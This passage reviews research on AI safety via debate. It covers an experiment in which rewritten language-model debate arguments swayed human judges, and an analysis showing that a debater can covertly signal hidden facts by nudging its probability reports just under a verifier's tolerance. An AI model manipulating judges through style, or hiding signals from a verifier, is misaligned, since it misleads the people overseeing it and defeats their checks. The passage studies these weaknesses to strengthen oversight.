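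In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone could sway human judges. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. The researchers rewrote the case against either the real culprit or the innocent suspect, adding jargon, logical fallacies, length or repeated emphasis on early information. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

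The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Facts from the story were supposed to constrain both sides, so the result is evidence against the assumption that a judge responds only to the facts. The evidence is weaker for length, because the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason.

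The experiment's design also favoured manipulation. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the new wording. Only one side used the techniques in each debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether their effects would cancel out if both sides used them.

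### A correct verdict with selective evidence

The theorems about debate guarantee a correct verdict, but they can leave the debaters some choice over what else the judge learns. In the dispute over four documents, suppose the receipt didn't exist. B's debater could then win with the photograph alone and choose whether to show the diary. If the diary also contained damaging information about someone unrelated to the dispute, that choice could influence the judge's opinion of that person.

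Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a mathematical version of this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using the 2023 doubly-efficient protocol. A debater reports a probability at each step, and the verifier rules against it only if a challenged report is far enough from the verifier's own estimate. For the least sensitive problems in one standard case, the required distance is 1/600. A debater can therefore signal a hidden fact without losing by making its reports slightly too high or too low. Each signal carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

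One proposed remedy is to check for small errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this signalling but requires more work from the verifier. The result shows that such a channel exists, but not that language models use it or that judges would notice the signal. Most debate experiments would miss the effect because they record only whether the judge answered the question correctly, not what else the judge came to believe.
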